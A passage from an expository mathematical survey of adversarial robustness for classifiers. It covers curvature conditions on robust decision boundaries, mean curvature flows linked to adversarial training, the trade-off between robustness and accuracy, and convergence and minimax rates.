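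In higher dimensions the edges of the strip are surfaces parallel to the boundary, and their areas differ from the boundary's. Moving an arc of a circle of radius $r$ outward by $\varepsilon$ multiplies its length by $(r+\varepsilon)/r$, and moving it inward by $\varepsilon$ multiplies its length by $(r-\varepsilon)/r$. With the curvature $\kappa = 1/r$, these factors are $1+\varepsilon\kappa$ and $1-\varepsilon\kappa$. A surface in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ principal curvatures $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_{d-1}$, one for each of $d-1$ perpendicular directions along the surface, counted as positive where $A$ bulges outward. Moving a small patch outward by $\varepsilon$ multiplies its length in the $i$-th direction by $1+\varepsilon\kappa_i$, so its area is multiplied by the product of these factors.

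Now push the boundary outward near a point $x$. The outer edge of the strip moves by the same amount and exposes class-0 inputs in proportion to its stretched area. The inner edge moves too, and protects class-1 inputs in proportion to its compressed area. (The push also tilts the boundary slightly, but to first order this only slides points along the parallel surfaces.) Balancing the two effects gives the condition that García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, derived for Euclidean attacks:

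$$\rho_1(x-\varepsilon n)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1-\varepsilon\kappa_i) \;=\; \rho_0(x+\varepsilon n)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1+\varepsilon\kappa_i),$$

where $n$ is the unit normal pointing out of $A$. Their derivation assumes that the signed distance to the boundary is smooth up to a distance of $2\varepsilon$ on both sides. This rules out sharp bends and also keeps separate pieces of the boundary from coming too close to each other.

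The products can be very large in high dimension. For a circle of radius $100\varepsilon$ in the plane, the class-1 density at the inner edge must be only 2% higher than the class-0 density at the outer edge. For a sphere of the same radius in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image, it must be about 6.3 million times as high. Such boundaries are possible because densities in high dimension can change that fast over short distances, but a boundary that bulges in every direction needs a very steep change from one class to the other.

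### Mean curvature at small radius

For small $\varepsilon$, the two products are approximately $1-\varepsilon H$ and $1+\varepsilon H$, where $H = \sum_i \kappa_i$ is the mean curvature. The densities at the edges are approximately $\rho_1 - \varepsilon\,\partial_n\rho_1$ and $\rho_0 + \varepsilon\,\partial_n\rho_0$, where $\partial_n$ is the rate of change in the outward direction. If we multiply out, drop terms of order $\varepsilon^2$ and write $\rho = \rho_0 + \rho_1$, the condition becomes

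$$\rho_1 - \rho_0 = \varepsilon\,(\partial_n \rho + \rho H).$$

Where the total density is constant, class 1 is therefore still the more likely class at points where the optimal boundary bulges outward. The robust classifier excludes from class 1 some points that the Bayes classifier includes, which makes its boundary smaller. The other term, $\partial_n\rho$, shifts the boundary towards sparser data.

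The bracket is the first variation of the weighted perimeter, which means the rate at which $\int_{\partial A}\rho\,dS$ changes when we push the boundary outward. Pushing a patch by a small distance $\psi$ changes its area by the fraction $H\psi$ and the density on it by $\psi\,\partial_n\rho$. Together these change the patch's contribution by $\psi(\partial_n\rho + \rho H)\,dS$. The same push changes the standard risk by $\psi(\rho_0-\rho_1)\,dS$. The expanded condition is therefore exactly the condition for a stationary point of

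$$R(A) + \varepsilon\int_{\partial A}\rho\,dS.$$

García Trillos and Murray made this comparison before they and Bungert found the exact identity with the nonlocal perimeter.

In a region where the classes tie, the left side of the expanded condition is zero, so $\partial_n\rho + \rho H = 0$. This is the equation of the weighted minimal surfaces from the previous section. If $\rho$ is constant, it reduces to $H = 0$. If $\rho$ is proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the distance from a fixed point in the plane, every circle around that point satisfies the equation, because all these circles have the same weighted length.

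When the densities are equal and constant, the exact condition in two and three dimensions reduces to $H=0$ at every radius for which the derivation is valid. In four dimensions it becomes $\kappa_1+\kappa_2+\kappa_3+\varepsilon^2\kappa_1\kappa_2\kappa_3 = 0$, so the optimal boundary is only approximately a minimal surface.

### The radius as time

Finding the best robust classifier at a given radius is hard, but at radius zero the answer is the Bayes classifier. García Trillos and Murray therefore start there and follow the boundary as $\varepsilon$ increases, treating the radius as time. On a line, differentiating the condition at a right end $b$ gives an ordinary differential equation:

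$$\frac{db}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{\rho_0'(b+\varepsilon)+\rho_1'(b-\varepsilon)}{\rho_0'(b+\varepsilon)-\rho_1'(b-\varepsilon)}.$$

Each endpoint has its own equation, so a standard solver can compute the whole decision set without any optimization. In one example, the classes are equally common, class 1 is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 0 is normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 between −2.57 and 1.24. At radius 0.5, solving the endpoint equations gives −3.92 and 1.68. The interval grows because the total density falls off on both sides of it.

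They prove that on a line, if the two densities cross at different slopes and meet some mild technical conditions, this solution is a global minimizer for all sufficiently small radii. In higher dimensions the boundary starts to move outward at the speed

$$v = -\frac{\partial_n\rho+\rho H}{\partial_n(\rho_0-\rho_1)}.$$

The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, which contradicts its own worked example. The denominator measures how quickly class 0 overtakes class 1 as we cross the Bayes boundary. Where it is large, moving the boundary greatly reduces accuracy, so the optimal boundary hardly moves.

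The worked example has data spread evenly over a unit ball, and an input at distance $s$ from the centre has label 0 with probability $s$. The Bayes classifier assigns label 1 within distance 1/2. In the plane, the exact condition for a disc of radius $r$ is

$$(r+\varepsilon)^2 = (1-r+\varepsilon)(r-\varepsilon), \quad\text{so}\quad r = \tfrac14\Big(1+\sqrt{1-8\varepsilon-16\varepsilon^2}\Big).$$

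The total density is constant, so only curvature moves the boundary, which starts moving inward at speed 1. We can compare the exact disc with the disc that minimizes the standard risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the ordinary weighted perimeter, and with a disc whose boundary keeps moving at its initial speed.

| Attack radius | Disc radius, exact condition | Disc radius, ordinary perimeter penalty | Disc radius, constant initial speed |
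|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.480 |
| 0.05 | 0.437 | 0.444 | 0.450 |
| 0.08 | 0.377 | 0.400 | 0.420 |

In $d$ dimensions the initial speed is $d-1$, so the small-radius formulas are accurate over a smaller range of radii as the dimension grows.

### Where the smooth description fails

The disc example also shows that a minimizer can stop following the solution given by the equation. Labelling everything 0 gives an adversarial risk of 1/3 at every attack radius. From an attack radius of about 0.089, this is lower than the risk of any concentric disc with label 1, although the best such disc still has radius 0.35. The optimal region therefore disappears abruptly, while the formula continues to give a disc up to an attack radius of about 0.104. García Trillos and Murray expect changes of this kind at isolated attack radii, where two different sets tie for the lowest risk, and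 restrict their theorems to small radii for this reason.

In higher dimensions, their theorem also assumes that the evolution equation has a smooth solution, which they could not verify. Under this assumption, the solution is a global minimizer for small radii if the densities are smooth and the denominator of $v$ stays above a positive constant along the Bayes boundary. The explicit formula for $v$ holds only at radius zero. At a positive radius, the equation also contains the rates at which the normal and the curvatures change with $\varepsilon$, and they suspect, but do not prove, that it has solutions even for a short time.

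The Bayes boundary, where the motion starts, may not be smooth even when the densities are. If four identical round, bell-shaped clusters sit at the corners of a square and diagonally opposite clusters share a label, the Bayes boundary is a cross, which has no tangent at its centre. The gradient of $\rho_0-\rho_1$ is zero there, so the formula for $v$ divides by zero. The gradient is also zero throughout a tied region, so the formula fails there too, and there is no unique Bayes boundary to start from.

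Smoothness can also break down at a larger radius. If the boundary bends inward or outward with a radius of curvature equal to $\varepsilon$, one of the stretching factors reaches zero and the parallel surface develops a corner. If two pieces of the boundary are closer than $2\varepsilon$, their strips overlap and the balance at one piece depends on the other. García Trillos and Murray called it "completely unclear" whether singularities appear or disappear as the radius grows. Morris and colleagues use the condition only as a heuristic to estimate how far the robust boundary lies from the Bayes boundary, and they prove the bounds by other means.

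### Mean curvature flow and one step of adversarial training

The formula for $v$ resembles the one for mean curvature flow, in which every point of a surface moves inward at a speed equal to the mean curvature. This flow reduces area as fast as possible for a given amount of motion. For example, a circle of radius $r_0$ shrinks to radius $\sqrt{r_0^2-2t}$ at time $t$ and vanishes at $t = r_0^2/2$.

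Almgren, Taylor and Wang showed in 1993 how to approximate the flow by solving a sequence of minimization problems. Given the current set $A_k$ and a time step $h$, the next set minimizes

$$\mathrm{Per}(A) + \frac1h\int_{A\,\triangle\,A_k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_k)\,dx,$$

where $A\,\triangle\,A_k$ is the region in which the two sets differ. Consider an outward shift by a small distance $s$. Per unit of area, it changes the perimeter by $Hs$ and adds $s^2/(2h)$ to the second term, because the points in the relabelled layer lie at distances from 0 to $s$. The sum is smallest at $s = -hH$, so the boundary moves inward by the curvature times the time step.

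Adversarial training involves a similar trade-off, between standard risk and a perimeter penalty. Close to the Bayes boundary, the accuracy lost by relabelling a point is $|\rho_1-\rho_0|$, which grows roughly in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Shifting the boundary by $s$ therefore raises standard risk by about $\tfrac12 g s^2$, where $g = \partial_n(\rho_0-\rho_1)$ measures the contrast between the classes, and changes the perimeter penalty by $\varepsilon s(\partial_n\rho+\rho H)$. The best shift is $\varepsilon v$, with the same $v$ as before. In this approximation, adversarial training moves the boundary once from its Bayes position, by a distance that depends on $g$. Solving the problem again at the same radius gives the same boundary, so repeating it doesn't produce a flow.

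### A modified step, repeated many times

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, change the problem so that repetition has an effect. They start from a Bayes classifier $A_0$ and choose each $A_{k+1}$ to minimize

$$\int_{A\,\triangle\,A_k}\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_k)}{\varepsilon}\,\rho(x)\,dx + \mathrm{Per}_{\varepsilon}(A).$$

The perimeter is the nonlocal one from adversarial training, but the first term now penalizes disagreement with the previous classifier instead of errors against the true labels. This penalty increases with distance from the previous classifier's boundary. Without the distance factor, relabelling a thin layer of thickness $s$ would add about $\rho s/\varepsilon$ to the first term, while reducing the perimeter only by an amount proportional to $s$. For small $\varepsilon$, relabelling would therefore always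 increase the objective, and if $A_0$ is smooth, the scheme would never move from $A_0$.

Bungert, Laux and Stinson interpret the scheme as preparation for an adversary with a total budget $T$. This adversary can move data only on the scale $\varepsilon$ at a time, but can react to each new classifier, up to $T/\varepsilon$ times. Finding the distance to a decision boundary takes a lot of computation in high dimension, so they suggest approximating it with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change to an input that alters its label.

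A step may have several solutions. One can be selected by replacing the set with a function and solving a version of the image-denoising problem. The "noisy image" is the signed distance to the boundary of $A_k$, positive inside the set, and the penalty is the nonlocal total variation. The next set consists of the points where the solution is positive. This adapts Chambolle's version of the Almgren–Taylor–Wang scheme, with the signs reversed because the adversarial total variation depends on which side of the boundary has label 1.

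Their theorem treats step $k$ as time $k\varepsilon$ and lets $\varepsilon$ tend to zero. The sets then converge, both in volume and in Hausdorff distance, to a surface that starts at the Bayes boundary and moves outward at the speed

$$V = -\big(H+\partial_n\log\rho\big).$$

This is weighted mean curvature flow. The result assumes continuously differentiable class densities, a total density between two positive constants, a bounded convex domain, and a Bayes classifier with a $C^2$ boundary that stays away from the edge of the domain. It holds until the first singularity, such as when a region vanishes, a neck pinches off or the boundary reaches the edge of the domain. The main difficulty in the proof is that $\varepsilon$ is both the time step and the width of the strip, so the perimeter becomes local only as fast as the time step shrinks.

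The theorem describes a procedure that solves about $T/\varepsilon$ modified problems, whereas ordinary adversarial training solves one problem and keeps the true labels in its error term. Time in the theorem also doesn't measure a network's training progress, because every step finds an exact minimizer among all measurable sets. The two procedures give very different results in the disc example. (Its class densities have a kink at the centre, which violates the theorem's assumptions but has no effect near the boundary.) With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, adversarial training shrinks the disc from radius 0.5 to 0.490 and stops. The flow starts at speed 2 instead of 1, so one modified step gives a radius of about 0.48. By time 0.1, which corresponds to ten steps, the flow has reduced the radius to 0.22, and the disc vanishes at time 0.125.

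Bungert, Laux and Stinson suggest that adversarial training may work because it makes the decision boundary locally as short as possible. The formula for $v$ is more direct evidence for this than their theorem because it concerns the original problem, but it describes only the start of the motion. The formula also qualifies their suggestion, because $v$ includes the pull towards sparse data and the resistance from the contrast between the classes.

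### Flows with a fixed radius

In the scheme above, the strip becomes thinner as the time steps become shorter, so the limit depends only on the local shape of the boundary. If we instead keep the strip's width fixed while the time step tends to zero, we obtain a nonlocal flow. Chambolle, Morini and Ponsiglione studied such a flow in *A Non-Local Mean Curvature Flow and its semi-implicit time-discrete approximation*, with image denoising in mind and without data densities. Its speed is the nonlocal curvature

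$$\kappa_r = \frac{1}{2r}\Big[\prod_i(1+r\kappa_i)-\prod_i(1-r\kappa_i)\Big],$$

where $r$ is the fixed width of the strip on each side. This is the difference between the two sides of the first-order condition when both densities equal 1/2, divided by the radius. In the plane and in three dimensions it equals the ordinary mean curvature, as long as the strips from different pieces of the boundary don't overlap.

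If a part of the set is thinner than $2r$, the strips from its two sides overlap inside it. The far edge of one side's inner strip then lies in area that the other side's strips already cover, so moving that edge has no effect and the second product drops out. A straight side of a thin neck therefore has nonlocal curvature $1/(2r)$ instead of zero, and the neck narrows. *On a Minkowski geometric flow in the plane* (2017) gives an example of a smooth, connected set that breaks into pieces for this reason. Under ordinary mean curvature flow in the plane, a region bounded by a single smooth closed curve always shrinks to a point without splitting.

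The nonlocal curvature is not always well defined. For a rectangle with sides 2 and 4 and a strip of width 1, the inner strips from the two long sides just meet in the middle. Whether the inner strip contributes to the curvature of one long side then depends on how both sides move, so that side's curvature can't be defined separately. Chambolle, Morini and Ponsiglione avoid this problem by averaging the perimeter over a range of radii. They construct a flow for the averaged perimeter by solving a sequence of minimization problems, but they prove uniqueness only after smoothing the equation further.

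Cagnetti, Morini and Reggiani (2026) removed the need for averaging. Bungert and Schmitt explain that this approach, like that of Bungert, Laux and Stinson, solves a nonlocal denoising problem at each step, but it separates the time step from the radius, so the limiting flow remains nonlocal. Anastasi, Cagnetti and Morini (2026), in *Anisotropic Minkowski flows*, extend this work from round balls to the balls of any norm, including the cubes used in $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They prove that the flow exists and is unique for starting sets with compact boundaries, in a formulation that follows all the level sets of a function at once.

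They then let the radius tend to zero and obtain the ordinary curvature flow for that norm, unless the evolving boundary thickens into a region with positive volume. Nobody had proved this before, even for round balls. The result helps explain the geometry of the penalty under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a question García Trillos and Murray had left open. But it leaves out the class densities, so it doesn't predict how a classifier's boundary moves.

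## How far does robustness push the boundary from the most accurate one?

The most robust decision set usually differs from the most accurate one, so maximizing robustness reduces accuracy. How much accuracy is lost depends on how far the attack pushes the decision boundary from the Bayes boundary and how much data lies between the two.

### The conflict between robustness and accuracy

The first theoretical results suggested a severe conflict between robustness and accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images when training data are plentiful, although it improves accuracy when data are scarce, at least for handwritten digits. To explain this, they constructed data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust.

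In their example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\mu = 3/\sqrt d$ times the label. With 10,000 weak features, $\mu$ is only 0.03, but the sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius $2\mu = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature to the mean of the other class, which reduces this to 0.1%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only the sign of that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

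To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one, and the adversary can create that disagreement at will. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

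Nakkiran (2019) observed in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* that people seem to recognize images both accurately and robustly. If so, the data allow both, and current classifiers may trade one for the other because they are too simple. In his example, each of $n$ coordinates equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With 100,000 coordinates, the sign of their sum is wrong for only about one input in ten billion. But the sum is typically about 2,000 away from zero, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 1/2 can shift it by 50,000. Under this attack, every linear rule fails on at least a fixed share of inputs, however many coordinates there are. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack.

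In the example, all inputs lie at the corners of a cube, and the attack balls around different corners are disjoint smaller cubes. A robust decision set only has to give each small cube a single label. The rounding rule does this with a boundary that follows the coordinate planes between the corners, while a linear rule's flat boundary cuts through many of the small cubes.

A second construction shows that a robust decision set may exist but take too long to compute to be useful. One small coordinate reveals the label, and the other coordinates encode it in a way that takes exponential time to decode. A classifier can be accurate by reading the small coordinate, but the attack can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to decode the others. Theorems about all measurable sets don't account for this computation time.

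Morris and colleagues describe both results as statements about linear classifiers and present their own theorem as the counterpart for flexible ones. The description fits Nakkiran's first example, but the bound of Tsipras and colleagues holds for every decision set. Their bound doesn't contradict the new theorem, which fixes the data and lets the radius shrink. Tsipras and colleagues use a radius as large as the difference between the class means in each weak feature. At a quarter of that radius, the averaging rule still has 93% accuracy under attack.

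### From convergence to a rate

The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from a point of either set to the other set. Morris and Murray proved that, when the Bayes classifier is unique, the robust classifier converges to it in this distance as the attack radius shrinks to zero. The result holds within any bounded region, provided that the densities are continuous and bounded. If the classes tie on a whole region, the proof still shows that, for any chosen margin, once the radius is small enough, the robust classifier contains every point deeper than the margin inside the smallest Bayes classifier and no point farther than the margin outside the largest one. Any stray island must therefore lie in or near the tied region.

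They also obtained a rate of $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is very weak in high dimensions. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it gives 0.32 in the plane but 0.994 in the 784 dimensions of a small digit image. To halve the bound for such images, we would have to divide the attack radius by $2^{786}$.

The bound depends on the dimension because its proof repeats a volume estimate. Suppose that class 0 is denser than class 1 by at least $\gamma$ throughout a ball of radius $R$, but the robust set $A$ has a point near the ball's centre. The dilation of that point alone has a volume of order $\varepsilon^d$. Since $A$ is a minimizer, deleting the ball from it cannot lower the risk, which limits the volume of $A^\varepsilon$ in the ball to order $\varepsilon/\gamma$. Repeating the argument in smaller balls with well-chosen radii gains another factor of $\varepsilon/\gamma$ each time. After $d$ repetitions,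 the limit falls below $\varepsilon^d$, which is a contradiction, but only if $\varepsilon$ is smaller than about $R\gamma^{d+1}$. Near the Bayes boundary, $R$ and $\gamma$ are both proportional to the distance from it, so the argument excludes only points farther from the boundary than a multiple of $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. Morris and Murray called these estimates crude and expected the true rate to be of order $\varepsilon$.

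In October 2026, Morris and colleagues removed the dimension from the exponent. For a Bayes classifier $A_0$ and any adversarial minimizer $A_\varepsilon$, they prove that within a bounded region

$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \le \begin{cases} C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is Lipschitz},\\ C\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth}.\end{cases}$$

A Lipschitz boundary is locally the graph of a function with bounded slope, so it can have corners but no cusps. For Euclidean attacks, "smooth" means $C^{1,1}$.

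The theorem also needs the data to be non-degenerate. The densities must be continuous, with a positive sum everywhere, and near the Bayes boundary they must not change faster than in proportion to distance. The main condition is that the gap between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary:

$$|\rho_0(x)-\rho_1(x)| \ge c\,\mathrm{dist}(x,\partial A_0).$$

If the gap grows more slowly, relabelling points near the boundary costs less accuracy, so the boundary can move farther.

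The constant $C$ still depends on the dimension, and in the smooth case it grows in proportion to $d$ if the other characteristics of the data stay fixed. This agrees with the ball example in the previous section, where the boundary starts to move at speed $d-1$. The bound is therefore informative only when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$.

### Cutting out a ball

If the robust boundary is smooth, the order-$\varepsilon$ bound follows quickly from the first-order condition. For an arbitrary minimizer $A$, Morris and colleagues instead show that if $A$ extended too far beyond $A_0$, removing a ball from $A$ would lower its adversarial risk.

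Let $x_*$ be the point of the erosion $A^{-\varepsilon}$ farthest from $A_0$, and let $D$ be its distance from $A_0$. Deleting the ball of radius $r+\varepsilon$ around $x_*$ from $A$ makes all class-0 inputs within $r$ of $x_*$ safe, but class-1 inputs within $r+2\varepsilon$ of $x_*$ may stop being safe.

To compare the gain with the loss, shrink the ball of radius $r+2\varepsilon$ onto the ball of radius $r$. This moves every point by less than $2\varepsilon$. If a class-1 input was safe before the cut, every point within $2\varepsilon$ of it lies in $A^\varepsilon$. Shrinking therefore takes the input to a place where class-0 inputs were vulnerable and are now safe. It also reduces volumes by a factor of $(1+2\varepsilon/r)^d$. The cut lowers the risk if, at every such place $x$,

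$$\rho_0(x) > \Big(1+\frac{2\varepsilon}{r}\Big)^{d}\rho_1(x'),$$

where $x'$ is the point that shrinks to $x$. For small $\varepsilon$, this holds if $\rho_0-\rho_1$ exceeds a multiple of $d\varepsilon/r$. No cut can lower the risk of a minimizer, so the gap must be smaller than this somewhere in the ball.

The two rates depend on how large a ball fits outside $A_0$. If the Bayes boundary may have corners, the proof uses a ball of radius $D/2$ around $x_*$, where the gap is at least of order $D$. So $D$ is at most of order $d\varepsilon/D$, and therefore at most of order $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. If the boundary is smooth, a ball of fixed radius fits farther out, just reaching the neighbourhood of $x_*$. Every point of this ball is at least $D$ away from $A_0$, and $D$ is at most of order $d\varepsilon$.

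The opening of $A$ has the same erosion as $A$ and is also a minimizer, so the bound on the erosion extends to $A$. Exchanging the labels gives the bound on the other side of the boundary.

This argument doesn't use the Lipschitz condition, so for any non-degenerate data, the robust classifier contains $A_0$ eroded by $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ and lies inside $A_0$ dilated by $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, apart from details at the edge of the bounded region. The Hausdorff distance can still be large if $A_0$ has a long, thin spike, because the robust classifier may drop the whole spike, leaving the tip far from the nearest point it labels 1. The Lipschitz condition rules out such spikes.

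### A disc and a corner

Morris and colleagues use two examples in the plane to argue that neither rate can be improved in general. They replace the adversarial risk with the standard risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the ordinary length of the boundary, and set the gap between the densities equal to the distance from the Bayes boundary. This corresponds to a total density of 1 near the boundary. (The total mass need not be 1, which only rescales the results.)

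Suppose first that the Bayes classifier is the unit disc, and shrink its radius by a small $r$. The classifier now mislabels a ring of width $r$ and length about $2\pi$. The gap in the ring rises from 0 to $r$ and averages $r/2$, so the standard risk increases by about $\pi r^2$. The boundary becomes shorter by $2\pi r$, which saves $2\pi\varepsilon r$. The difference $\pi r^2 - 2\pi\varepsilon r$ is smallest at $r = \varepsilon$. (The paper prints the cost as $\pi(1-r)^2$, which is a slip.)

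The disc also shows why the gap condition matters. If the gap were the square of the distance from the boundary, shrinking the disc by $r$ would add only about $2\pi r^3/3$ to the error, and the best shift would be $\sqrt\varepsilon$, even though the boundary is smooth.

Now suppose the Bayes classifier has a right-angled corner, and we round it with an arc of radius $r$ that touches both sides. The arc replaces two segments of total length $2r$ with a quarter circle of length $\pi r/2$, which lowers the perimeter term by $0.43\,\varepsilon r$. The piece cut off has an area of order $r^2$ and a gap of order $r$, and integrating the distance to the original boundary over it gives an added classification error of $0.019\,r^3$. The radius that minimizes the total is therefore about $2.7\sqrt\varepsilon$, and the tip of the set moves inward by $(\sqrt2-1)r$, or about $1.1\sqrt\varepsilon$.

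At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the edge of the disc moves by 0.010 and the tip of the corner by 0.113. At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the tip moves more than a hundred times as far as the edge of the disc. Morris and colleagues present these calculations as heuristic because they use ordinary perimeter and compare only discs with discs and arcs with arcs.

Whether a corner gets rounded depends on the attack norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an axis-parallel square counts as smooth, and the order-$\varepsilon$ bound applies to it. Cutting off its corner diagonally replaces two edge segments of length $s$ with one of length $\sqrt2 s$, but a diagonal edge counts $\sqrt2$ times as much per unit of length, so the cut leaves the weighted length unchanged at $2s$.

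### Distance, accuracy and adversarial risk

The distance between the boundaries is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. The table compares the two examples over a length of 1 on each side of the corner.

| | Disc | Disc at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | Corner | Corner at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance between the boundaries | $\varepsilon$ | 0.010 | $1.1\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.113 |
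| Added standard risk | $\pi\varepsilon^2$ | 0.0003 | $0.39\,\varepsilon^{3/2}$ | 0.0004 |
| Adversarial risk minus the lowest standard risk | about $2\pi\varepsilon$ | 0.063 | about $2\varepsilon$ | 0.019 |

The added standard risk is the relabelled volume times the gap in that region. For the disc, both are proportional to the shift, so the added risk grows as the square of the shift. At the corner, the boundary moves much farther, but only along a stretch of length $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the relabelled area is of order $\varepsilon$ and the gap is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

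The adversarial risk is much larger because it includes the strip along the whole boundary. The width of the strip is proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the two classes are almost equally common in it, so moving the boundary slightly has little effect on the risk. Keeping the Bayes classifier would raise the adversarial risk at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ by only 0.0003 for the disc and 0.0008 for the corner. For data like these and small radii, the most accurate classifier is also almost the most robust one.

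### Locating the boundary from a sample

Morris and colleagues also prove their two bounds for classifiers trained on $n$ random data points. As in the graph model of Bungert and Stinson, the data points are the only possible inputs. With probability tending to 1 as $n$ grows, the minimizer on the sample is within order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of the true Bayes classifier, or within order $\varepsilon$ in the smooth case.

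The theorem requires a dense sample. The distance $\delta_n$ from the graph model is roughly $n^{-1/d}$ in three or more dimensions. It must be below a multiple of $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ in the Lipschitz case and slightly below $\varepsilon^2$ in the smooth case. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the smooth case needs about $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ samples, which is $10^{20}$ when $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

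Part of this number comes from the proof. Any method that locates the boundary to within $\varepsilon$ should need data in every ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which takes about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples, or $10^{10}$ in the same example. The proof needs data in every ball of radius $\varepsilon^2$ because it compares the sample with the true distribution on the region it cuts out. The error in this comparison comes from points near the region's edge, and almost all of a thin sliver is near its edge. The proof therefore uses a radius for the cut, chosen from many, that leaves no such sliver. It relies on an inequality for the volume near the edge of a union of balls. ChatGPT 5.6 found the first proof of this inequality, which extended the theorem to norms with corners, such as $\ell_\infty$.

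The theorem also requires both class densities to stay above a positive constant throughout the region, a condition that Bungert and Stinson rejected as unreasonable for classification.

### Measuring risk instead of distance

A learner can achieve low risk even if it misplaces the boundary in places where this does little harm. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) determine how low the adversarial risk can be for a given sample size and attack radius. They study Euclidean attacks on inputs from a unit cube.

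They measure excess risk from the lowest possible standard risk $R^*$. Let $E_\varepsilon(A) = R_\varepsilon(A) - R^*$, and let $E_0(A)$ be the same difference without an attack. The boundary susceptibility probability $B_\varepsilon(A)$ is the probability that the attack ball around a random input contains both labels. For every classifier and every distribution,

$$\tfrac12\big(E_0(A)+B_\varepsilon(A)\big) \le E_\varepsilon(A) \le E_0(A)+B_\varepsilon(A).$$

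This follows from considering each input separately. If the classifier assigns a single label to the whole attack ball, the attack changes nothing, and the input contributes only to the ordinary excess risk. If the ball contains both labels, the adversary can always cause an error. The Bayes classifier's error probability at that input is between 0 and 1/2, so the excess there is between 1/2 and 1.

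For the two bell curves at radius 0.5, 24% of inputs lie in the two strips, so these bounds put the Bayes classifier's excess adversarial risk between 12% and 24%. The perimeter identity gives the exact value, 15%, but requires both class densities. For a given decision set, $B_\varepsilon$ depends on where the inputs lie but not on their labels, which makes it easier to bound.

### Erase or retain

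The achievable risk depends on two properties of the data. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that an input at $x$ has label 1. The first property is the smoothness $\beta$ of $p$. For $\beta \le 1$, $p$ changes by at most a constant times $h^\beta$ over a distance $h$, and larger values of $\beta$ also limit its derivatives. The second is the margin exponent $\alpha$, which limits how many inputs are ambiguous. The probability that $p(x)$ is within $t$ of 1/2 is at most a constant times $t^\alpha$.

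Suppose that $p$ crosses 1/2 inside some interval and differs from 1/2 by about $h^\beta$ on a stretch of length $h$ on each side of the crossing. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the crossing by giving the whole interval one label. It is then wrong on one of the stretches, which costs about $h\cdot h^\beta = h^{\beta+1}$.
- It can retain the crossing by using both labels. The inputs near the change of label are then open to attack, which costs about $\varepsilon$.

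The most harmful crossings are those for which both options give the same loss, so that $h = \varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$. The margin condition allows about $h^{\alpha\beta-1}$ crossings of this size. If $\alpha\beta < 1$, that number grows as $h$ shrinks, so the total loss exceeds order $\varepsilon$. For example, with $\beta = 1$, $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, there are about ten crossings of size 0.01, and the total loss is about 0.001.

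These lower bounds hold for every classifier, and Zhang, Peng and Yang construct a method that matches them up to constants. The result is a minimax rate, the lowest excess risk that a learning method can guarantee for every distribution with the given $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $p$ is equally smooth in all directions, the rate is

$$n^{-\beta(1+\alpha)/(2\beta+d)} + \psi(\varepsilon).$$

The first term is the usual error of learning from $n$ samples, and $\psi(\varepsilon)$ is the cost of the attack:

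| Data | Cost of the attack, $\psi(\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|
| $\alpha\beta<1$ | $\varepsilon^{\beta(1+\alpha)/(\beta+1)}$ |
| $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta>1$ | $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| $\alpha\beta>1$, or $\alpha\beta=1$ and $\beta\le1$ | $\varepsilon$ |

The logarithm appears when $\alpha\beta = 1$ and $\beta > 1$ because the data can then contain a crossing at each of about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ scales, and each crossing contributes about $\varepsilon$. The disc and the corner belong in the last row, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$. If $p$ is smoother in some directions than in others, $\psi$ depends only on the least smooth direction, while the learning error depends on an average over all directions.

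The excess error $\psi(\varepsilon)$ remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. But $\psi(\varepsilon)$ is the value for the worst distribution at each radius, and that distribution may have more crossings as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For a fixed distribution with a smooth boundary of finite length, the excess error is of order $\varepsilon$.

Achieving low risk takes far fewer samples than placing the boundary accurately. For $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about a million samples reduce the learning error to the order of the risk added by the attack, again ignoring constants. More data beyond that bring little improvement.

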